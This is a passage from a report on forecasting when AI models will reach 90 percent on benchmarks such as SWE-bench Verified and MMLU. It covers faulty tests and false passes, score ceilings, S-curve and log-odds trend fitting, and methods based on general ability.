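False passes can lift a model's score over a threshold. If the share of problems a model solves correctly is a, and a wrong program passes with probability w, its expected score is a + (1 − a) × w. A model that solved 85 percent of the APPS interview problems would score 90 percent if a third of its wrong programs passed. For current models on APPS, w could be much lower than a third, because the AlphaCode estimate comes from a weak model with thousands of attempts.

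SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, has the same weakness. Its 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects, and the projects' developers wrote most of its tests to check their own fixes. These tests can easily miss a mistake that appears only in a different fix. In one task from Django, a tool for building websites, the program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 AI-written fixes passed without the conversion.

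Estimates of how often this happens depend on how hard researchers look:

- **Running more of the developers' tests.** *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 7.8 percent of passing fixes were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of such audits, give matching counts: 68 of 877 fixes failed when researchers ran all the developers' tests instead of a selection.
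- **Comparing behaviour.** Among the same 877 fixes, 260 behaved differently from the developers' version on newly generated inputs. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51.
- **Adding a few tests.** *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents could pass 5.3 percent of the tasks without fixing the bug, which inflated their scores by only 2.3 percent.
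- **Attacking the tests.** Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write fixes that were subtly wrong but passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests that caught them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing fixes from 30 leading agents, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

The last figure is the most dramatic, but stricter tests aren't always better. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, and they had to correct those tests. With those tasks left out, the new tests still rejected 1,683 fixes, or 15.2 percent. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of programs can't increase the number that pass. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the new tests are right.

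### Valid programs that fail

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500, some of which were still faulty.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the 500 tasks were still faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, checked 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If that rate of 35 percent holds for all 85, about 6 percent of the benchmark is invalid. The estimate rises to 10 percent if tasks that only one or two of the agents solved are faulty just as often. With m at 0, the ceiling would be between 90 and 95 percent, which leaves little or no room above a 90 percent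 target.

A later audit by OpenAI found more faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem that they reported. They concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

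- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5 percent).** These reject working programs because of details that the task never mentioned. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a valid fix that uses another one fails.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8 percent).** These check for things that the task didn't ask for. One set of developers' changes fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
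- **Other faults (5.1 percent).**

The second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If a perfect solver failed all of them, it would score 83.6 percent, so no model could legitimately reach the forecast 90 percent.

OpenAI chose its sample because a model had failed on it, so, as Wu and colleagues warn, the 59.4 percent error rate in that sample cannot be applied to all 500 tasks. But if the engineers correctly judged 82 tasks to be faulty, at least 16.4 percent of the benchmark is faulty. Faults of this kind are probably rare among the other 362 tasks, because o3 solved those consistently, which it could hardly have done if the tests rejected most reasonable fixes.

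Brand and Denain found faults in 35 percent of the tasks they audited, while OpenAI found them in 59 percent. The choice of sample does not easily explain this gap, because Brand and Denain looked only at tasks that every agent had failed, where faults should be most common. The two groups of reviewers most likely used different standards for deciding whether a task was unfair or just hard.

### Scores above a supposed ceiling

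A ceiling of 83.6 percent assumes that a model never passes a faulty task, but OpenAI's results contradict this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, GPT-5.2 passed at least 38 percent of the faulty tasks, and its ceiling rises to about 90 percent.

A model may pass a seemingly unfair test by guessing an unstated function name from the project's naming conventions, as a good programmer might, or by recalling the real fix. In one Django task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django. The reviewers may also have been wrong to call a task nearly impossible.

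Looking back at forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had kept scores near 80 percent. It noted that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested. That is more than 83.6 percent, but it doesn't show that a single model could do as well. Pooling results from many models, like giving one model many attempts, also counts lucky guesses and false passes.

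SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, is a clearer case. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent), while human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. That suggests a ceiling of about 70 percent, but the best models had already reached 80.3 percent.

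Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks with weak tests, which are easier to pass. In the agents' review, 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks had weak tests and 23.3 percent had other faults. A model that failed every task with other faults could score at most 76.7 percent. A model that scored 80.3 percent must therefore have passed at least 15 percent of those tasks, and more if it failed any of the rest of the benchmark.

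Testers can also change the highest possible score by changing the set of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that the group leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic repaired the unreliable tasks and used all 500 for its later models. Leaving out 16 tasks could raise a model's score by up to 3.2 points if it would have failed them all. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be much smaller, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in another setup.

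Forecasters should therefore treat a ceiling as an estimate with a margin of several points. A forecast that rules out a score above 84 percent on SWE-bench Verified assumes that 82 human judgements are right and that models never guess what a test requires.

### Corrected benchmarks

Researchers can correct a benchmark by removing faulty items, changing the answer key, adding tests or rewriting the tasks. MMLU-Redux mostly relies on removal. It labels the faults but leaves the original answers in place, so testers can calculate a score from the sound questions alone. HumanEval+ keeps the original problems but corrects the reference solutions and adds tests.

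Models now do much of this work. In 2024, Gema and colleagues asked four models to find the faults in MMLU and judged the results too unreliable to use. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had audited 2,265 programming tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents (*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, 2026). The models had to back up every reported error by running code. To show that a test was too strict, they had to write an alternative fix that it rejected. To show that a test was too weak, they had to find an input on which a passing fix went wrong. The models also decided whether an alternative fix was reasonable, which was still a matter of opinion.

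The audit also repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirements to the description. A repair counted only if two models agreed that it didn't give away the solution and the task then passed a full rerun of the audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. As Wu and colleagues note about a similar method in SWE-bench Pro, adding requirements changes the task because the model no longer has to work out what a vague bug report means.

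Forecasters should therefore specify which version of a benchmark they mean. In 2023, GPT-4 was less than two points short of 90 percent on HumanEval but almost 14 points short on HumanEval+. The Metaculus question on general AI mentions MMLU and APPS but no corrected version of either, so a judge would presumably use the original answer key and tests, including their mistakes.

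## Extending the trend in scores

The simplest way to forecast when a model will score 90 percent is to plot the best score to date against time, draw a line through the points and see when it crosses 90. The forecaster has to choose which scores to plot, how far back to start and what shape of line to draw, and each choice can change the forecast date by months.

### A worked forecast for MMLU

In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the creators of MMLU, made a forecast of this kind for the best MMLU score that would be reached by 30 June 2023. He published his reasoning along with the numbers. A score counted if it came from a paper or a company's official announcement and the model had not been specially trained on MMLU's own data.

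He started from the benchmark's leaderboard:

| Date | Model | MMLU score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9 |
| July 2020 | GPT-3 with extra training for the task | 53.9 |
| October 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0 |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5 |

Scores rose unevenly, by 11.1 points in the 14 months from UnifiedQA to Gopher and then by 7.5 points in less than four months. Steinhardt chose a rate of about 1.2 points a month, which is also the average from GPT-3 to Chinchilla (23.6 points in 20 months). He left out the version of GPT-3 with extra training. If he had started from its score of 53.9 percent, the rate would have been 0.7 points a month.

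Progress on many older benchmarks had been fast at first and then slowed. Steinhardt thought MMLU was already past its fast early period, so he assumed only a modest slowdown, to 75 percent of the earlier rate. That gives 1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points for the year.

He then noticed that two existing models had different strengths. Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical and technical text, scored 75.0 percent on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects when it answered each question many times and its most common answer counted. Chinchilla scored 54.9 percent on them. These subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a model that matched Minerva there and Chinchilla everywhere else would score:

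67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2 percent

Nobody had built such a model, and Steinhardt put the chance that someone would do so within the year at about 65 percent. But he treated 74.2 percent as roughly what existing methods could already reach, and started from there. Other improvements he thought of, such as giving the model a calculator, would add about 5 points, for a score of 79.2. Adding the slowed trend instead gave 85 percent, and adding the trend without the slowdown gave 89. He leaned towards 83, between these estimates.

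Finally, Steinhardt allowed for a year without a new leading model. He counted six such models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If releases come at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18 percent. In that case, the score would probably stay between 67.5 and 74.2. Including this possibility lowered his median to 82 percent. He gave a one-in-four chance to a score below 77 and the same to a score above 89.

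The calculation may count some progress twice. Developers improve the best score partly by combining the strengths of earlier models, so a forecast that starts from 74.2 and adds a year of the usual trend includes some of that gain in both the starting score and the trend.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reports that GPT-4 had set the record with 86.4 percent. That was at the 66th percentile of his forecast, so he had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year after Chinchilla, so the best score had risen by about 1.6 points a month, which was faster than before, although he had expected progress to slow down.

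Steinhardt rated his reasoning as fairly good. He had correctly expected the gains to come from better language models in general, with little work aimed at MMLU itself, but he had underestimated how much larger models would help. He had also expected better prompting to contribute. Publicly known prompting methods would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally reported a result with them. He drew other lessons from this forecast and his forecast for MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems: training data improves as well as model size, companies may use tricks they don't publish, and a new model can be worse than an old one in some respects.

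In the MATH forecast, by comparison, the allowance for slowdown worked. The best score had risen from 6.9 to 50.3 percent in about 16 months, and another year at that pace would have brought it to 85 percent. Steinhardt assumed 60 percent of the earlier pace, which gave 71 percent, and the actual score was 69.6 percent. He had allowed for more slowdown on MATH, where recent gains had been much faster, but he could not have known from past scores alone that progress would slow down on one benchmark and speed up on the other.

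### From straight lines to S-curves

A straight-line forecast eventually gives impossible scores. If the best MMLU score had risen 1.2 points a month from GPT-4's 86.4 percent, it would have passed 100 percent in early 2024 and reached 103 by May. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, and it scored 88.7 percent, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of language models.

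Scores slow down near the top because a benchmark's items differ in difficulty. When a model gets about half of them right, many of the rest are only slightly too hard, so a small improvement adds many correct answers. Near the top, only the hardest items are left. Progress is also slow at the bottom, where almost every item is far too hard. The result is an S-curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores generally follow this shape, both over time and as developers use more computing power.

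The standard S-curve is the logistic function. If p is the score as a fraction and t is time, then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(at + b)))

Here a sets how fast the score grows and b sets when. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), the share right divided by the share wrong. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = at + b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, and the right-hand side is a straight line. A forecaster can convert each score to log-odds, fit a line as before, and convert the answer back to a percentage. The result can never exceed 100 percent. A constant slope means the odds change by the same factor every year.

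| Score (percent) | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99 | 99 | 4.60 |

On this scale, going from 80 to 90 percent takes slightly longer than going from 90 to 95, and going from 90 to 99 takes longer than going from 50 to 90.

### The fit for SWE-bench Verified

Kaliaperumal applied this method in August 2026 to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. He fitted a line to the log-odds of 14 scores from October 2024 to July 2026 and found that the odds of success grew by a factor of about 5.8 a year. The line accounts for 78 percent of the variation in the log-odds (an R-squared of 0.78).

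With a yearly growth factor g, the time between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, divided by ln(g). From 50 to 90 percent the odds rise from 1 to 9:

ln(9) / ln(5.8) = 2.20 / 1.76 = 1.25 years

Raising a score from 80 to 90 percent means raising the odds from 4 to 9, which takes ln(2.25) / ln(5.8) = 0.46 years, or about five and a half months. At this growth rate in the odds, a model's monthly gain shrinks from about 3.7 points at a score of 50 percent to 1.3 points at 90 percent.

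The actual growth was far less regular than a single factor suggests. This table uses milestones from Kaliaperumal's review:

| Period | Scores (percent) | Growth in the odds over the period | Same growth as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0, to Claude Opus 4, 72.5 | 2.7 times | 5.6 |
| May to November 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 72.5, to Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8 | 1.3 times | 1.6 |
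| November 2025 to April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8, to GPT-5.5, 85.1 | 1.7 times | 3.7 |
| April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5, 85.1, to Claude Opus 5, 97.0 | 5.7 times | about 1,000 |

A forecaster in April 2026 would have had data from only the first three periods. The best score rose from 49.0 to 85.1 percent in 18 months, a yearly factor of 3.3. At that rate, it would have reached about 88 percent in July. The factor of 5.8 includes the July results, so it fits the past scores better than a forecast made in April could have.

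Kaliaperumal warns that his data cover only 22 months and mix developers' own scores with independent ones, and that the growth factor is a rough estimate, not a stable law. The mixture does not explain the jump in 2026, however. Vals AI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 with the same simple software and found an even larger gap, with scores of 82.6 and 97.0 percent. Some of the increase may come from models having seen the tasks in training.

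Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near the top. On 500 tasks, four more correct solutions raise the odds from 1 to 1.03 for a model that starts at 50 percent, but from 25 to 32 for one that starts at 96.2 percent, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampling error alone gives Claude Opus 5's score a 95 percent interval of about 95.5 to 98.5 percent, which corresponds to odds of 21 to 66. A few tasks in the latest results can therefore noticeably change the slope of a line fitted to log-odds.

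### Adding a ceiling and a guessing floor

The logistic function above runs from 0 to 100 percent. Faulty items can put a benchmark's ceiling below 100, and guessing can put its floor above 0. With a ceiling c and a floor f, the formula becomes:

p = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−(at + b)))

The logarithm of (p − f) / (c − p) now follows a straight line. This ratio is the distance above the floor divided by the distance below the ceiling.

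Suppose SWE-bench Verified had a ceiling of 93 percent and no guessing floor. The ratio of points scored to points remaining below the ceiling would be 50/43 = 1.16 at a score of 50 percent and 90/3 = 30 at 90 percent. The time between those scores would be ln(30/1.16) / ln(5.8), or about 1.85 years, compared with 1.25 years with a ceiling of 100 percent. The next table repeats this calculation for other ceilings at the same growth rate.

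| Ceiling (percent) | Months from 50 to 90 percent | Months from 80 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5.5 |
| 95 | 19 | 8 |
| 93 | 22 | 11 |
| 91 | 29 | 17 |

The 93 percent ceiling is only an illustration, since models have scored 97 percent. But the same pattern applies to any benchmark whose ceiling is close to the target. Lowering the ceiling by two points has little effect on the forecast if the ceiling starts at 100 percent, but a large effect if it starts at 93.

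A forecaster who lowers the ceiling on scores should also refit the growth rate, because keeping the old rate overstates the delay. If scores rose from 50 to 80 percent in nine and a half months, the yearly growth factor is 5.8 with a ceiling of 100 percent and 8.3 with a ceiling of 93 percent. With the lower ceiling, going from 80 to 90 percent takes nine months at the refitted rate, compared with eleven at the old rate. Nine months is still well over the five and a half it takes with a ceiling of 100 percent.

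Some benchmarks have no obvious maximum. RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research tasks, compares a model's results with reference solutions and human attempts, so a score can exceed 1. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) fitted an S-curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of around 2.0. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the forecast date for a score of 1.5 by about half a year. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) put the ceiling for the same benchmark at 1.67.

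For MMLU, the choice of floor and ceiling both affect the forecast. The table below shows the forecasts that different trend lines would have given in mid-2022. Each line passes through the same two scores, GPT-3's 43.9 percent in July 2020 and Chinchilla's 67.5 percent in March 2022. The ceiling of 96 percent is the midpoint of the 95 to 97 percent range estimated earlier from the benchmark's faulty questions.

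| Shape | Score on 30 June 2023 (percent) | Date of 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 85.1 | November 2023 |
| S-curve from 0 to 100 | 81.1 | October 2024 |
| S-curve from 25 to 100 | 83.7 | March 2024 |
| S-curve from 25 to 96 | 82.5 | August 2024 |

Including the floor moves the date about six months earlier. Random guessing would account for more than half of GPT-3's 43.9 percent, so the growth up to Chinchilla was proportionally larger than the raw scores suggest. Adding the ceiling then moves the date about five months later.

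GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, above all four lines. The straight line came closest, but only because progress happened to speed up by more than the error caused by the line's shape.

### Too few points to see the shape

The best score to date changes only when a model beats it, so even several years of results may give fewer than ten data points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted straight lines and two kinds of S-curve to the best scores on five benchmarks and compared the fits using a measure called AIC. A lower AIC is better, and it falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra adjustable number.

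On MMLU, the logistic S-curve and the straight line fit about equally well, scoring 25.9 and 27.0 (lower is better). MMLU had only seven data points, which could hardly test an S-curve with four adjustable parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the S-curve fit clearly better, scoring 16.7 to the straight line's 29.6. The straight line fit best on two mathematics benchmarks, even though scores can't keep rising in a straight line for long.

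The fits also estimated the ceiling at 94 percent for MMLU, which is plausible given its faulty questions, and at 104 percent for HumanEval, which is impossible. Fitting the ceiling to the scores can therefore give a useless number, so it is safer to estimate it from an audit of the test items.

The same problem led to a dispute over data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted its data with an R-squared of 0.98. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the data for the same 15 leading models. Its turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. They said the data could not rule out either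 shape.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replied that the next model released did not follow their curve. The essay compares them to energy forecasters who kept predicting that solar growth was about to level off. It argues that if nobody understands what drives a trend, the best default is to assume an even chance that it will last at least as long again. For AI progress since 2019, this gives a 22 percent chance of a change within two years. By the same rule, a 22-month trend, like the one for SWE-bench Verified, has about a 59 percent chance of lasting another 15 months.

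Unlike task length, accuracy has a maximum, so forecasters agree that benchmark scores will eventually level off. They can still disagree about whether the log-odds of a correct answer will keep rising in a straight line until then. The reply shows that it is hard to predict when the trend will bend, but one new model is weak evidence about the long run.

### New training methods and the choice of start date

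Some improvements are too sudden for a smooth curve to predict. In mid-2022, Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7 to 50 percent, and earlier scores gave no sign of a jump that large.

A new method can also change the growth rate for years. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

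If progress sped up partway through the data, averaging the years before and after will give a rate that is too slow for the period ahead. Using only the later years avoids this but leaves fewer points and assumes that the faster pace will last. A speed-up may not affect every benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, which was based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. The fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up might not be visible in it.

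The starting score matters as much as the starting date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025. The survey form first gave the current best as 55.0 percent, and the organisers updated it to 71.7 percent after results for OpenAI's o3. With a yearly growth factor of 5.8, starting from 55.0 percent gives 88 percent a year later, while starting from 71.7 percent gives 94 percent.

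The result was 80.9 percent. Measured from 71.7 percent, the odds had grown by a factor of only 1.7 in the year. Some respondents had expected a fast rise because the benchmark was on the "steep part of the s-curve", but an S-curve is steepest at 50 percent, so that argument was already getting weaker by 72 percent.

### Scores that nobody reports

The plot includes only scores that someone chose to measure and publish. Krakauer's table of 39 major models has an MMLU score for 77 percent of them but a SWE-bench Verified score for only 21 percent, partly because many of the models are older than SWE-bench Verified. Developers also have a reason to publish a new model's scores on the benchmarks where it does well. A missing result can make the best score to date too low, as probably happened with MMLU in 2023, when nobody had reported GPT-4's score with better prompting.

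Changes in the test setup can look like progress in the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues ran it with simple agent software, which lets a model run commands and edit files. The best public system built on the same model scored 62.2 percent. If the two results had come out a year apart, a plot of best scores would have shown a 29-point rise with no change in the model.

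Reporting may also stop just as scores approach the target. OpenAI has dropped SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because the best scores are so close to the top. A forecaster who needs a score from a particular tester may never get one.

### How large the errors have been

Before these fits against time, researchers more often predicted scores from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The best-known test of that approach is David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, from January 2024. Owen took results from eleven kinds of language model, whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000, and checked whether smaller models' scores predicted those of models trained with ten times the compute.

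Predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points, while predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by an average of 18. Averaging over many tasks lets some of the errors cancel. This is encouraging for forecasting MMLU's mean across 57 subjects, but much less so for forecasting the lowest subject score, which the older Metaculus wording also required.

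Owen's method is harder to use now because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for their leading models. It also leaves out the compute that reasoning models use while answering.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), confirmed that scores on single tasks can follow irregular trends. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores improve as models get better at predicting text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On others, scores fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Small changes in the setup, such as the number of answer choices, could make a smooth trend irregular. MMLU scores rose in both of the setups the paper compared, although the shape of the trend and the noise differed.

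Even when scores follow a trend, a logistic function may not describe it best. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compared logistic fits with a small neural network trained on the past scores of other models. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 3.56 percentage points for the logistic fits and 1.99 for the network. Both figures are for openly available models whose developers had released many intermediate versions, which gives a forecaster far more data than a handful of record scores.

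Pimpale and colleagues tested the method closest to the one in this section. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted S-curves to the best scores by release date in the earlier part of the data and used them to predict the later part. The typical error was 12.5 percentage points. It was 11.9 points when they used compute instead of release date, and 8.2 when they used release date to predict a general ability score and that score to predict the benchmark result. These figures are all uncertain because few models set a new best score in the test periods.

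An error of 12.5 points is large for a forecast about a 90 percent threshold. If a forecaster expects 77.5 percent on the day the best model reaches 90, and the odds grow by a factor of 5.8 a year, the forecast date for 90 percent will be about six and a half months late.

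## Forecasting through a measure of general ability

A curve fitted to one benchmark's scores leaves out what other benchmarks show about the same models. To use that information, some forecasters first estimate one number for each model's general ability and extend the trend in that number. They then convert the expected ability into a score on the benchmark they care about.

A measure of general ability helps most when a benchmark is new or when models already score near its maximum. A new benchmark has scores for only a few models, often close to zero, so there is no trend to extend. But the same models usually have results on other benchmarks, some with years of earlier scores. When scores are near the maximum, a much better model may gain only a point or two, and harder benchmarks show more clearly how fast models are improving.

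The forum essay *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much less precisely a benchmark score indicates a model's general ability when the score is near the top. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general ability score, which for the best models has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If a model scores 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the essay estimates its ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points (about three weeks of progress). If the model scores 95 percent, the estimate is 176, give or take 4 points (about three and a half months of progress). The margin at 95 percent may be too wide, because the calculation assumes that scores near the top are as noisy as scores in the middle, and they tend to be less noisy.

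### Six methods and a forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two of them go straight from training compute or release date to the score. The other four go through one of two measures of ability:

- **The first principal component.** This starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The component is the weighted sum of a model's scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. Earlier research had found that it accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in scores.
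- **A chess-style rating.** On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as wins and losses do for chess players. The rating has no maximum, but it only has meaning relative to the other models on the site.

The two steps use different shapes:

ability = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g × ability + h)))

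The researchers fitted the straight line to the leading models only, but fitted the S-curve to all the models because they expected ability and score to be related in the same way for leading and ordinary models. This second step therefore uses far more data than a plot of record scores does.

To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for leading models on six benchmarks.

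| Measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chess-style rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method that used compute to predict the rating performed worst, although the relationship between the two had been close to linear (an R-squared above 0.91). A close fit to past data evidently doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The ranking of the methods is uncertain, since some of the test periods lasted only two months.

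For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the method that had come second, which predicts a model's rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. They chose it because nearly all leading models had a rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores and companies had mostly stopped publishing compute figures.

The paper gives two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. One uses results from 17 models that the researchers ran themselves with simple agent software. The other also uses the best results from public leaderboards, where developers had tuned their software for the benchmark.

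| Setup | Forecast for January 2026 (percent) | Comparable result (percent) | Forecast date of 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent software | 54 | 76.8 | January 2028 |
| Best public setup | 87 | 80.9 | March 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored both 80.9 percent, the best result from the end of 2025, and 76.8 percent, on a February 2026 leaderboard reported in gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Every model on that leaderboard works through a plain command line and, as the software developer Simon Willison notes, gets the same system prompt.

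The forecast was therefore about 23 points too low for simple software and 6 points too high for the best setups. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of setup, but it was about 4.

They had warned that their method ignored models that use more computing to think before they answer, so it might be too conservative. It did prove too conservative for simple software, but not for the best setups. One likely reason is that the best setups of 2024 already used extra computing on each task, for example by retrying after a failure, so their scores included some of the benefit. Reasoning models can do more of this work without special software.

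Some of the 23-point error probably comes from the test setup. Pimpale and colleagues got only about 33 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Kaliaperumal's review lists it at 49.0 percent, though perhaps for a different version. The software Pimpale's team used stopped after 50 messages, which may have been too few. Epoch AI upgraded its agent software and token limits in February 2026, and scores on the benchmark rose significantly. A forecast that assumes "simple software" can therefore be wrong if such software improves by the time later models are tested.

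The forecast date for the best setups was much more accurate than the forecast score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". Commenters under *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, give the model's SWE-bench Verified score as 93.9 percent. The card's date is about a month after the forecast date and well inside the 95 percent interval of October 2025 to September 2027. But the close match was partly luck, because the forecast was for a smooth rise through 87 percent in January, while the best score stayed near 81 percent all winter and then jumped.

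The date for simple software was at least 18 months too late, since Vals AI measured 97.0 percent with such software in July 2026.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

A chess-style rating requires a steady supply of human votes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues instead estimated ability from benchmark scores that already existed. Their statistical model gives each AI model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

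score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic S-curve from the previous section. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. Test designers use a similar method, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

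The researchers fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible combinations, which is enough to link models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If model A beats model B on one benchmark, and B beats C on another, the fit can place all three on one scale. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

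The fit uses no release dates, yet the ability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). A forecaster can therefore extend that line and convert the result to a benchmark score. The conversion accounts for scores levelling off near 100 percent.

Ho and colleagues checked the method in several ways:

- **An earlier forecast.** They extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year. It slightly underestimated progress. This was a hard test, because they deliberately chose a date just before the first reasoning models.
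- **Fit to individual scores.** On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R-squared between predicted and actual scores was 0.71. With more than 40 scores it was 0.81.
- **Dropping benchmarks.** They removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost unchanged.
- **Predicting something else.** Ability also predicted how long a task METR found that a model could do, with an R-squared of 0.85. The median for single benchmarks was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than guessing the average.

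Only the first of these checks was a real forecast, and it tested the trend in ability. Ho and colleagues did not test forecast dates for reaching a given score on a given benchmark, which also depend on the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope. They think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on those benchmarks yet. If so, forecast dates for reaching 90 percent on them will tend to be too late.

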